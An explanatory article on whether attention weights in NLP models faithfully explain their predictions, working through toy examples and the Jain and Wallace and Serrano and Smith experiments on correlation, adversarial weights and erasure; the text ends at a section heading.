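# Attention weights as explanations, and training losses that make word-level and sentence-level attention agree

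## What attention weights are and what it means for them to explain a choice

Attention is a component of neural networks that process language. The network computes a number for each word in a text, called an attention weight, and uses these numbers to take a weighted average of its internal representations of the words. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced the mechanism for machine translation in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014). Their system computes a new average over the words of the source sentence for each word of the translation. Researchers soon added attention to classifiers, question-answering systems and summarisers, and today's language models use many layers of it.

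Attention weights are never negative and always sum to 1, so they look like shares of responsibility. Software can display them as a heatmap, a copy of the text with the heavily weighted words shaded dark, and people tend to read the dark words as the reason for the model's choice. In an example from *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023), a model receives two sentences, one saying that John travelled to the garden and one saying that Sandra did, and must answer the question "Where is Sandra?" The largest weight falls on "garden", which suggests that this word was crucial to the answer.

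Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued against reading attention weights as explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether the weights explain a choice depends on what sort of explanation one wants. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Model for Extractive and Abstractive Summarization using Inconsistency Loss*, had already trained a summariser with an extra penalty, an agreement loss, that pushes its attention over words to agree with its selection of sentences. They wanted better summaries, but a model whose levels of attention agree also looks easier to explain. Whether it is depends on what the weights do inside the model.

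### From scores to a weighted average

For example, a model might have to decide whether the review "Pretty awful service" is positive. The first part of the network, called an encoder, turns each word into a vector, which is a usually long list of numbers. To keep the arithmetic easy to follow, this example uses one invented number per word: +4 for "pretty", −3 for "awful" and −1 for "service". Higher numbers favour a positive verdict.

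The attention layer first scores each word, using a small function with learned parameters to compare the word's vector with a query. The query may represent a question the model has to answer, or it may be a learned vector that stays the same for every text. Suppose the scores are 0, 2 and 1.

A function called softmax then converts the scores into weights. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total:

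α_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are 0.090 for "pretty", 0.665 for "awful" and 0.245 for "service".

The last step is to take the weighted average, 0.090 × 4 + 0.665 × (−3) + 0.245 × (−1) = −1.88. An output layer then turns this number into a probability. If it uses the standard logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^1.88), the review has a 0.132 probability of being positive. Serrano and Smith (2019) point out in *Is Attention Interpretable?* that the many variants of attention all multiply values by non-negative weights and sum the results.

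Even in this toy example, the weights are an imperfect guide to what matters. Setting the weight of "awful" to zero and rescaling the other two to sum to 1 raises the probability from 0.132 to 0.585, which reverses the verdict. The word with the largest weight therefore matters most. But removing "service" in the same way lowers the probability to 0.103, while removing "pretty" lowers it to 0.079. "Pretty" has little more than a third of the weight of "service", yet removing it shifts the output nearly twice as far. This happens because the value of "service" is close to the average, so removing it changes the average little, while the value of "pretty" is far from it. An attention weight sets how much of a vector enters the average, but the vector's effect on the output also depends on its contents and on the layers that follow.

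An erasure test measures how a model's output changes when something is removed. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) proposed it as a general method in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. The erased piece can be an input word, a unit in a middle layer or a single dimension of a word's vector. A piece's importance score is the relative change in the log-likelihood that the model assigns to the correct label. The score is negative when the model does better without the piece. Li et al. also searched for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the model's decision.

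### Vectors that carry their neighbours

The toy example left out a step that most of these models have. Before the attention layer, the encoder mixes information between words, so the vector at each position is a contextualised representation. In the recurrent networks at the centre of the 2019 dispute, the encoder processes the text once from left to right and once from right to left, then joins the two results at each word. *Factored Neural Machine Translation* (2016) describes such a vector as representing the full sentence with a strong focus on the current word. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, do the mixing with attention itself, in successive layers, and according to *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) they mix strongly.

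Suppose the encoder makes the vector at "service" an equal mix of its own and that of "awful", so that its value becomes −2, and the model puts all its attention on that position. The heatmap would shade "service" and leave "awful" white, although "awful" supplied half of the average, and the more negative half. In this toy example, one could divide the weight between the two words afterwards, but a real encoder mixes vectors nonlinearly, so there is no such simple division. Jain and Wallace suspected that this was the problem with recurrent models, because the network computes attention on states that any word may have influenced, and people then display the weights against the original words.

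Mixing can also make the word vectors more alike, and the more alike they are, the less the attention weights affect the output. If the encoder gave all three words the same vector, every set of weights would produce the same average and hence the same output, though no encoder goes that far.

It also matters whether one erases a word or its attention weight. Deleting the word "awful" from the input removes it from every vector. Setting its attention weight to zero removes only the vector at its own position, so any information about the word that the encoder has copied into neighbouring vectors remains. Serrano and Smith erase weights to isolate the attention layer from the encoder before it. They acknowledge that this tests a low standard of interpretability, namely whether the weights describe the importance of the attention layer's own inputs. A model could pass this test even if a heatmap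 of its weights over the words is misleading.

### Words within sentences, sentences within documents

In *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, Yang et al. (2016) apply attention twice. An encoder contextualises the words of each sentence, and word-level attention averages them into a sentence vector. The query for this attention is a learned vector, which they liken to the fixed question of which word is informative. A second encoder contextualises the sentence vectors, and sentence-level attention averages them into a document vector, which the classifier uses. The model is trained only on document labels, such as star ratings, without annotations of which words or sentences matter.

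A word can have a high attention weight within a sentence that itself has a low weight, because the word weights in each sentence must sum to 1 however irrelevant the sentence is. Suppose one sentence has a weight of 0.05 and a word in it has 0.8 of that sentence's attention, while a second sentence has a weight of 0.6 and its highest-weighted word has only 0.3. Multiplying each word's weight by its sentence's weight gives the first word 0.04 of the document's attention and the second 0.18.

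The way designers combine word and sentence weights for display affects what a reader sees. Yang and colleagues multiply the word weight by the square root of the sentence weight, so that important words in unimportant sentences stay visible. In the example above, this shrinks the second word's lead from 4.5 times to 1.3 times. One of their heatmaps shows a favourable restaurant review that contains the phrase "I don't even like scallops", which sounds like a complaint on its own. The phrase receives little weight, and they conclude that this is because the model used the context of the whole review. That may well be right, but whether a heatmap can support such a conclusion is in dispute.

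Summarisation combines the word and sentence levels differently. An extractive summariser copies whole sentences from the article, while an abstractive one writes new text word by word, which usually reads better but leaves more room for error. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, a news story about a new chicken recipe at McDonald's mentions near its end that Panera Bread plans to drop artificial colours by 2016, and the abstractive summary wrongly attributes this plan to McDonald's.

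Their own system contains both kinds of model. The extractive part, the selector, gives each sentence a score β between 0 and 1, its probability of belonging in the summary. Sentences are scored separately and the scores need not sum to 1, so five sentences can all score 0.9. The abstractive part computes word-level attention α over the entire article, afresh for every word it writes. These weights sum to 1 across the article, so a heavy weight on one word leaves less for the others. When that word is in a low-scoring sentence, the model is drawing on a sentence that its selector would leave out, and the agreement loss penalises this disagreement.

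Researchers usually grade summaries with ROUGE, a family of scores that Lin (2004) defined in *ROUGE* to measure the overlap between a machine's summary and reference summaries written by people. Ganesan, in *What is ROUGE and how it works for evaluation of summaries?*, gives an example in which the machine writes "the cat was found under the bed" and the reference is "the cat was under the bed". Recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the machine's summary, 6 of 6. Precision is the share of the machine's words that appear in the reference, 6 of 7. A summary can raise its recall just by being longer, so most comparisons use F1, which is twice the product of recall and precision divided by their sum, here 0.92. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, gaps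 allowed. All of these scores measure overlap in wording, so replacing Panera Bread with McDonald's in a summary lowers its score very little.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that interpretability papers had often confused. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. It is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other, and they regard one that is plausible but unfaithful as possibly the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation as an account of how the model actually reached it.

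They also invent a system to show how much the two can differ. It highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon do better with these heatmaps than without them, because they learn that sensible-looking highlights mean a correct answer. Yet the heatmaps are unrelated to how the system decided.

Attention heatmaps can also mislead in less obvious ways. If a heatmap shades "awful" in "Pretty awful service", almost anyone will accept that word as the reason for a negative verdict, because they would have picked it themselves. They are relying on their knowledge of English, so they would accept the same heatmap from a model that had learned that very short reviews tend to be complaints and had encoded the length of the text in every vector. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg would exclude human ratings from any test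 of faithfulness. They also exclude human-provided correct answers. A faithful explanation of a mistake shows bad reasons, so a test that compares it with the right reasons will give it a lower score for being faithful.

Heatmaps also depend on the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently, which is often false in language. In "not bad", neither word has a fixed share of the meaning, and no pair of numbers over the two words describes their combined effect. Erasure has a related problem. If two sentences in a review are each enough for the verdict, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both appear unimportant. Researchers therefore also remove inputs in groups. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes when the highest-ranked inputs are removed, and sufficiency measures how close the output stays to the original when only those inputs remain.

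Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation method will prove faithful in every case. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two will disagree on some inputs, and a determined critic will find them. They call instead for assessing the degree to which a method is faithful for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. That seems the right standard for attention as well, though it makes a single counterexample less decisive.

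### Three questions, and how to measure the answers

Researchers have used "Is attention an explanation?" to ask several different questions. One is whether attention ranks the inputs by importance, so that a heavier weight means a larger effect on the output. Erasure tests address this question. Another is whether different weights would have changed the output. If not, it is hard to argue that the model made its choice because of the weights it had.

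The toy model shows that these questions can have different answers. If we keep the same three values but change the weights to 0 for "pretty", 0.44 for "awful" and 0.56 for "service", the average is still −1.88 and the probability is still 0.132. A heatmap of the new weights would present "service" as the main reason, but erasure under the original weights correctly picked out "awful". So finding different weights that give the same output does not by itself show that the original weights ranked the top word wrongly.

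Whether two levels of attention agree is a separate question from whether either explains the output, because agreement only compares one part of a model with another. Word-level attention and a sentence selector could both favour the opening sentence of every article, but neither would explain the summary if its words came from somewhere else.

Researchers measure how far an output or a set of weights has moved using a distance between distributions, which are lists of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. Total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers in two distributions. Erasing "awful" changed the model's output from 0.132 positive and 0.868 negative to 0.585 positive and 0.415 negative. Both numbers changed by 0.453, so the TVD is half of 0.906, which is 0.453. TVD ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions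 with no overlap.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence weighs ratios instead of differences:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

For two words with weights p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.5), the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.368. Swapping p and q gives about 0.511, so the direction matters. The divergence is infinite if a word has zero weight in q but nonzero weight in p.

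Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with the midpoint between them. The midpoint here is (0.7, 0.3), and the KL divergence from it is 0.116 for p and 0.087 for q. The JSD is the mean of the two, 0.102. Its maximum is ln 2, or about 0.693, which it reaches when no word has weight in both distributions. This maximum is the same for texts of any length. For the original and substitute weights over "Pretty awful service", the JSD is 0.074, while the TVD between the two outputs is zero.

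Jain and Wallace measure changes in the output with total variation distance (TVD) and changes in the attention weights with Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), as do Wiegreffe and Pinter. Serrano and Smith use JSD for the output, so a high JSD means a large change in the output in their paper and a large change in the attention weights in the other two.

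## Jain and Wallace's test: changing the weights while the prediction stays the same

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, the weights should correlate with other measures of how much each word matters. Changing the weights should also change the prediction correspondingly, because if two different sets of weights produce the same prediction, either set could equally well be its explanation. In their tests, neither property held consistently.

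Most of their models use a recurrent encoder, a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network), with a single attention layer on top. For comparison, they trained a much simpler model with an averaging encoder, which passes each word's vector through one small layer without mixing it with the vectors of other words. The two models work alike after the encoder.

The classification tasks included film reviews (single sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST, and whole reviews from IMDB), tweets about side effects of drugs, newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey, and hospital discharge summaries for patients with or without diabetes. For question answering, Jain and Wallace used CNN news articles and bAbI, a set of artificial stories like the one about Sandra and the garden. In another task, SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it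 or does neither. The average text length ranged from 8 words in the easiest bAbI task to more than 2,000 in one set of discharge summaries.

### Do the weights rank words by importance?

The first test compares attention with two other measures. One is the gradient, which is how fast the output would change if a word's entry in the input increased slightly. Jain and Wallace ignore its sign and hold the attention weights fixed while computing it, because they want to know how much a word matters given the attention shown in the heatmap. The other is leave-one-out, an erasure test that deletes one input word at a time.

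They compare the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the number of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings score near 0. In "Pretty awful service", attention ranked the words "awful", "service", "pretty", while erasure ranked them "awful", "pretty", "service". Two of the three pairs agree and one does not, so τ is 1/3.

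Here are the mean correlations for some of the tasks. Where Jain and Wallace report each class separately, the row names the class.

| Task | Attention and gradient, recurrent encoder | Attention and gradient, averaging encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, negative | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| IMDB, negative | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 20 Newsgroups, baseball | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
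| Discharge summaries, no diabetes | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Discharge summaries, diabetes | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI, two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| SNLI, neutral | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.44 |

With the recurrent encoder, the correlation is nearly always positive and modest. Statistical significance is a poor measure of its strength. The correlation with gradients is significant for practically every IMDB review but only about 59 per cent of SST sentences, although the SST correlations are slightly higher. The difference in significance arises because IMDB reviews are longer, averaging 179 words against 19 for SST sentences.

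The averaging encoder does better on every task, and the arithmetic shows why. Write v_t for the value at position t, a single number as in the toy example. The attention layer computes Σ_t α_t v_t. In the averaging model v_t depends only on word t, so with the weights held fixed, the gradient for that word is α_t multiplied by a factor that depends on the word and by another that is the same for all words. Leave-one-out behaves similarly. Deleting word t changes the average by

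α_t / (1 − α_t) × (average − v_t)

which again contains α_t. Both measures therefore have the attention weight built into them, and a good part of the agreement follows from that.

In the recurrent model, word t influences the values at every position, so its gradient is a sum over all positions, each with its own attention weight. A word with almost no weight can therefore have a large gradient through its heavily weighted neighbours. This fits Jain and Wallace's suspicion about recurrent models. The averaging encoder's correlation is also higher with leave-one-out, by about 0.375 on average. This simpler encoder classifies about as well as the recurrent one but is markedly worse at answering questions, so the 0.84 on bAbI comes from a model that is poor at the task.

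*Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal account of why attention over unmixed words tends to find the right ones. It studies a classifier with one attention layer directly over word vectors. After a single training step, each word's vector has moved along the direction the output layer uses to classify, by an amount proportional to how much more often the word occurs in positive texts than in negative ones. If the query then trains to convergence and settles on a direction, the largest weight in each text goes to the word that predicts the label, possibly tied with irrelevant words. The proof assumes that every text contains exactly one such word, which never occurs under the opposite label, and that all other words are equally common under both. Real reviews don't fit these assumptions neatly, but Wu and colleagues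 found a similar pattern in models trained on IMDB and Yelp.

### Shuffling the weights, then searching for different ones

The second test keeps the encoder's vectors fixed and randomly shuffles the attention weights across positions. Jain and Wallace do this 100 times for each text and take the median change in the output. When most of the weight is on one word, a shuffle almost always moves it to another, yet the prediction often barely changes. In every dataset, they found texts with a large maximum weight and a small median change.

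Random shuffles do not look for trouble. The third test does, by searching for several new sets of weights, α⁽¹⁾ to α⁽ᵏ⁾, that differ as much as possible from the original α̂ and from one another while leaving the prediction nearly unchanged:

maximise Σ_i JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α̂) + 1/(k(k−1)) Σ_{i<j} JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾)

subject to TVD(ŷ(x, α⁽ⁱ⁾), ŷ(x, α̂)) ≤ ε for every i

Here ŷ(x, α) is the model's output for text x under weights α. The first sum grows as the substitutes move further from the original weights, and the second grows as they differ more from one another. The tolerance ε is 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, where there are more possible answers and small changes add up. In practice, Jain and Wallace replace the strict limit with a heavy penalty for exceeding it, run a standard optimiser, and record for each text the largest JSD among the substitutes that stayed within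 ε.

For many texts, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the original and substitute weights was close to its maximum of 0.69, so the two sets of weights hardly overlapped. Such substitutes were only slightly harder to find when the original attention gave one word a high weight.

Their opening example is a film review whose writer calls the film a waste of time. The model gives it a 0.01 probability of being positive. The original heatmap highlights "waste" and the substitute highlights "was", but the output is 0.01 with both. For the same review, τ between attention and gradients is 0.29, and shuffling the weights changes the output by a median of 0.006.

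The tolerance ε lets the average move much further when the prediction is confident. Under a logistic output, a probability of 0.01 corresponds to an average of about −4.6 in the units of the toy example, and 0.02, which is still within ε, corresponds to −3.9. In the other direction, ε sets no lower limit on the average, because every probability below 0.01 is within 0.01 of the original. For a review at 0.5, the average could move by only 0.04 either way. Some of the extreme distances may reflect this difference. It does not make the heatmap a better explanation, because the prediction is just as firmly negative with the weight on "was" as with the weight on "waste".

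Summaries of patients with diabetes were the clearest exception. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a great deal, and the search found only alternative weights that resembled the originals. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words are near-certain signs of the disease, and that the predicted probability drops sharply when the model gives them too little weight. Similarly, in the toy review, "awful" is the only word with a value below the average of −1.88, so any weights that preserve the average exactly must give "awful" at least 0.44, however they treat the other two words. For patients without diabetes, the search found very different weights that left the output unchanged. This would be expected if the model predicts no diabetes because telling words are absent, since it would then hardly matter which words received the weight.

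Oddly, the first test gives attention a lower score for the patients with diabetes, even though changing the weights affects their predictions more. Kendall's τ between attention and gradients is 0.38 for these patients and 0.47 for those without diabetes, and the correlation with leave-one-out follows the same order.

### From the results to the title

The argument behind the title relies mainly on the second property. With the same encoder and output layer, the model reaches the same verdict whether the weight is on "waste" or "was". Someone who uses the first heatmap to name "waste" as the reason for the verdict is claiming that the model reached it because of where the weight fell, and the second heatmap would support the same claim about "was". Jain and Wallace say that the two words cannot both be responsible, and conclude that presenting either heatmap as the explanation would mislead.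 The weak correlations also rule out the fallback defense that attention at least resembles some better measure of importance.

As in the toy model, the substitutes show only that the original weights were not necessary for the output, and "waste" may still have been the most important word. Jain and Wallace also concede that several explanations of one prediction may be valid at once, as when a review contains two damning phrases and attention picks out one of them. They think the model should then highlight both, but accept that others may be satisfied with one sufficient reason. This concession would not help much with "was", because it is not a damning word. More likely, the recurrent encoder had already mixed "waste" into the vector at "was". Serrano and Smith set aside this kind of complication by erasing attention weights instead of words.

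Jain and Wallace also concede that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the substitute weights. The search sets the weights directly, without using the parameters that normally produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter based much of their reply on this objection.

The correlations also have weaknesses, including noise from irrelevant words. An IMDB review of average length has 179 words and so 15,931 pairs, and 89 per cent of those pairs compare two words outside the top ten. If attention ranked the ten most important words first, in the right order, and the rest at random, its expected τ would be only about 0.11. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that agreement could be strong among the top few words, but answer that noise should lower every correlation equally, whereas gradients and leave-one-out correlate with each other more strongly than attention does with either, by 0.2 or more on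 average, except on SNLI. This reply is fair but incomplete, because gradients and leave-one-out both measure a word's effect on the output. They may therefore agree about tiny effects as well as large ones, while attention could be right about the words that matter and arbitrary about the rest.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are not the ground truth about a model either, and that how strong a correlation ought to be is subjective. Leave-one-out has a somewhat better claim to being the ground truth, and *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes it as the slow method that faster ones try to approximate. But Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method in this family depends on assumptions, such as what it means for a word to be absent. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the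 median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, repeated the correlation test with five newer methods, including LIME, which deletes random groups of words and fits a simple additive formula to the resulting outputs. They tested DistilBERT, a small transformer, and a recurrent model like Jain and Wallace's. For DistilBERT, they used attention rollout to merge the attention of all layers into one score per word.

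On IMDB reviews, the recurrent model's results matched the 2019 pattern. The five methods correlated with one another at between 0.56 and 0.94, but attention correlated with them at only 0.20 to 0.25. On DistilBERT, the methods agreed with one another much less. Except for two pairs in which one method is built on the other, they correlated at 0.07 to 0.14, which was lower than attention's correlation with most of them. Even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which approximate the same theoretical quantity, correlated at only 0.11. For one sentence about a film, the heatmaps looked fairly similar and most of them highlighted "technically", yet the average τ was 0.01.

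Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by rank correlation. Their case is strong for transformers, because the other methods don't agree on a ranking for attention to match. It is weaker for the models that Jain and Wallace studied, because there the other methods largely agree with each other on film reviews, and attention differs from them. Neely and colleagues recommend instead that people check whether explanations fit human intuition, but this measures plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg had good reason to keep out of tests of faithfulness.

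Jain and Wallace's results still support a narrower claim than their title. For recurrent classifiers of this kind, a heatmap of attention over words is not by itself evidence of why the model decided as it did, and in many texts very different attention weights would have given the same decision. Jain and Wallace are more careful in the text than in the title. They restrict the warning to recurrent models at several points, leave translation and summarisation untested, and allow that other forms of attention may behave better.

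### What the weights leave out, in formulas

The experiments of 2019 could show that attention and gradients disagree, but not exactly where the disagreement comes from. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked this out for a model small enough to analyse. It has one attention layer followed by a linear output layer, and a score above zero means a positive review. The layer contains several heads, which are attention computations that run in parallel with separate weights, and the model averages their results. For a single head, the gradient of the score with respect to the vector of word t is

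α_t × [ W_vᵀ W_ℓᵀ + (1/√d) × W_ℓ(v_t − v̄) × W_kᵀ q ]

The matrix W_v turns a word's vector into its value v_t, W_k turns it into the key that the model compares with the query q, and W_ℓ is the output layer. The weighted average of the values is v̄, and d is the length of the keys. The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing the word's value. The second is the effect of changing its attention weight, and it is zero when the word's value equals the average, because changing the weight then leaves the average the same.

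So the attention weight is a factor in the gradient, which explains why the two often correlate. Jain and Wallace held the weights fixed, which removes the second term and leaves the same expression in the brackets for every word. If they had then measured importance by the length of the gradient, the ranking would have matched attention exactly in this one-head model, whatever the words contributed. Instead, they took the derivative at the word's own entry in the input, so the result also depends on the content of the word's vector.

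For LIME, Lopardo and colleagues derive an approximation that holds for long texts without repeated words. The coefficient of word t is roughly

3/2 × W_ℓ(α_t v_t − α_h v_h)

where α_h and v_h are the attention weight and value of the placeholder that LIME puts in the word's place. This is weight times value, passed through the output layer, less what the placeholder would have contributed. Applied to "Pretty awful service" with a placeholder whose value is zero, it gives scores proportional to 0.36 for "pretty", −2.00 for "awful" and −0.24 for "service". The order is the one that erasure gave, and the signs are right too. Attention weights have no signs, so a heatmap cannot distinguish a word that pushed towards the verdict from one that pushed against it. The weights also precede the output layer. If W_ℓ v_t is zero, the model ignores the word at the last step, and a heatmap may still shade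 it black.

In one review that Lopardo and colleagues show, all the methods give high importance to "questionable", but only attention ranks "popular" first. They conclude that gradients and LIME offer more insight than attention weights alone. Their formulas strongly support this for their small model, but the conclusion is less certain for deeper models. They trained a six-layer classifier and compared LIME with the average first-layer attention on one negative review. The correlation was −0.424, or 0.672 after removing the signs from LIME's coefficients, which suggests a real connection, but the result comes from a single document.

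LIME is also a poor standard for judging explanations of transformers, as Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) show in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*. LIME assumes that adding up a score for each word approximates the output. An additive formula must count a word again each time it is repeated, but attention averages identical vectors and returns the same vector. Without information about word position, a transformer therefore gives the same output for "awful", "awful awful" and "awful awful awful". From this they prove that such transformers cannot compute any additive formula except in trivial cases. Their experiments indicate that the problem remains when position information is included.

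Leemann and colleagues propose giving each word two numbers: a value, which is its effect on its own, and an importance, which sets how much it counts relative to other words. The toy model already does this, giving "awful" a value of −3 and an importance score of 2. An attention heatmap shows only the weights computed from the importance scores.

Recent work on language models supports the same conclusion. *Contribution Weights* (2026) combines each attention weight with the size and direction of the value vector it multiplies. The paper tests a measure by ranking the words of a text with it, removing the value vectors of the lowest-ranked words, and recording how much worse the model becomes at predicting the text. The combined measure predicted this damage better than raw attention did for every model, dataset and removal rate tested.

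Outside language, *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) compares a fake-speech detector's attention with the measured effect of removing its inputs. The correlation was 0.62 for replayed recordings and −0.28 for synthetic speech, where it was not statistically significant. The attention heatmap was nonetheless stable in both cases. With synthetic speech, the queries from one branch of the model consistently drew attention, but removing that branch made the detector more accurate.

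## Serrano and Smith's test: removing the most attended sentences and words

The encoder mixes information between words, which could account for much of the disagreement that Jain and Wallace found. Serrano and Smith avoided this complication by erasing attention weights instead of words, which is an easier test for attention to pass. Even so, attention was a noisy predictor of what mattered for the decision.

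### Zeroing weights and rerunning the final layer

The procedure starts with a trained classifier and a text that it has already classified. Serrano and Smith set one or more attention weights to zero, rescale the others to sum to 1, compute the new weighted average and rerun only the classification layer. If R is the set of removed items, each remaining weight becomes

α′_i = α_i / (1 − Σ_{j∈R} α_j)

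The toy example removed "awful" from the average in the same way. Without the rescaling, the average would shrink towards zero, and the classification layer would receive vectors unlike any in its training. Serrano and Smith record the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the old and new outputs, and whether the predicted class changes, which they call a decision flip.

This test is easier to pass than a test of whether the weights explain the whole model. The encoder's vectors stay as they are, so a heavy weight on "service" can pass even if most of the information in that vector came from "awful". Failing is more serious, because the weights would then misrank the vectors they multiply.

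Serrano and Smith test 24 models, one for each combination of two designs, three encoder options and four datasets. Half of the models follow the hierarchical design of Yang and colleagues, and in these Serrano and Smith test only the last attention layer, which is the attention over sentences. The other half are "flat" models with a single attention layer over all the words of the text. Each design is used with a recurrent encoder, a convolutional encoder or no encoder. In the convolutional encoder, a word's vector depends on at most two neighbours on either side. The models sort Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics or predict the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews.

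### Removing one sentence

The first test compares the item with the highest weight to another item drawn at random from the same text. For the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders, Serrano and Smith report these percentages of test texts:

| Does removing the top sentence change the decision? | Does removing a random sentence change it? | Yahoo Answers | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.5 | 2.2 |
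| Yes | No | 8.7 | 12.2 |
| No | Yes | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| No | No | 89.6 | 84.2 |

When only one of the two removals changes the decision, it is usually the removal of the top sentence, by nearly seven to one for Yahoo and nearly nine to one for IMDB. The ratio is smaller for Yelp (8.9 per cent against 1.9) and Amazon (7.6 against 2.7). Removing the top sentence also changes the output more, as measured by divergence, in the vast majority of texts. In most of the exceptions, the two sentences had nearly equal weights.

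It is easy for the most attended sentence to beat a random one, though. Removing an item with weight α and value v moves the average by α / (1 − α) × (average − v). The same expression applied to Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder, and here it holds for every encoder because the vectors stay fixed. The first factor is 1 for a weight of 0.5 and about 0.053 for a weight of 0.05. Removing the heavier item therefore moves the average more unless its value is less than a nineteenth as far from the average as the lighter item's.

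In the last row, removing the most attended sentence leaves the decision unchanged for about 91 per cent of Yahoo questions and 86 per cent of IMDB reviews, even though a Yahoo question averages only about six sentences. Even when the top sentence had 0.4 more weight than the random one, removing either often had nearly the same effect.

### Removing items until the decision flips

Single removals reveal little about the many texts in which neither one changes the decision. In their second test, Serrano and Smith therefore remove items from the top of a ranking downwards until the predicted class changes, and record the fraction removed. If a ranking puts the items that the decision depends on first, the class should change after a small fraction is removed.

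Ideally, they would compare this fraction with the smallest fraction of items whose removal flips the decision. Finding it can mean trying every subset, and a text of 20 sentences has more than a million, so they compare attention with three other rankings instead. The first is random, the second uses the gradient, meaning how fast the probability of the predicted class rises as an item's attention weight increases, and the third multiplies this gradient by the weight itself. They leave out texts whose predicted class does not change even when they replace the whole attention-weighted average with zeros.

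Removing words or sentences in order of attention often flipped the model's decision sooner than removing them in random order, but in many cases it took far more removals than the two gradient-based orders. In all 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In ten of these models, it needed fewer for more than half of the test texts. The gradient order ignores the size of the attention weights, and multiplying the gradients by those weights usually improved it only a little.

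When only the top item was removed, however, the gradient's choice flipped the decision less often than attention's in 14 of the 24 models. The top item by the product of the two flipped it more often than attention's in all 24. In the flat recurrent model for IMDB, for example, removing the top word changed the decision in 14.6 per cent of reviews under attention, 11.0 per cent under the gradient and 18.5 per cent under the product. So the attention weights carry information about importance, but they leave out some that the gradient supplies.

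Part of what they leave out is direction. Take an invented review with four sentences:

| Sentence | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| First complaint | 0.35 | −3 |
| Compliment | 0.30 | +2 |
| Second complaint | 0.25 | −4 |
| Faint praise | 0.10 | +1 |

The average is −1.35, so the verdict is negative. We remove sentences in order of attention, starting with the first complaint, which raises the average to −0.46. Removing the compliment next lowers the average to −2.57, making the verdict more negative than it was at the start. The decision flips only after the third removal, that of the second complaint. In the gradient order, we remove the two complaints first, and the decision flips after two removals.

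Serrano and Smith acknowledge that one could define importance more loosely, as influence towards any class, not just the predicted one. Under that definition, the compliment would deserve its attention weight, but it would still mislead someone who reads a heatmap to find the reasons for a negative prediction. None of the rankings in the experiment uses the size of the gradient without its sign, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from direction. Results from transformers suggest that direction matters a good deal. In the removal tests in *Contribution Weights*, multiplying attention by the size of the value vectors helped, and accounting for their direction brought the largest improvement.

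The predicted class also flipped late in the removals, whichever ranking Serrano and Smith followed. The flat models often spread their attention over hundreds of words, though softmax typically gives only a few of them a large weight. Serrano and Smith often had to remove many of the words with small weights too before the class changed, and in several cases the typical text kept its class until almost nothing was left. An explanation that listed hundreds of words would be of little use to a person, even if it were correct.

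The result depends on the task. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) reports that an ordinary LSTM's decisions flip similarly late, but that decisions flip quickly in question answering, where erasing the vectors of the answer words leaves the model unable to answer. Serrano and Smith warn that decision flips are too coarse a measure for translation or language modelling, since almost any removal might change the next word. Both versions of the test have nonetheless become standard. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) lists among its measures of faithfulness for language models the share of decisions that flip when the top word is removed and the average share of words that must be removed to flip a decision.

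### Recurrent, convolutional and absent encoders

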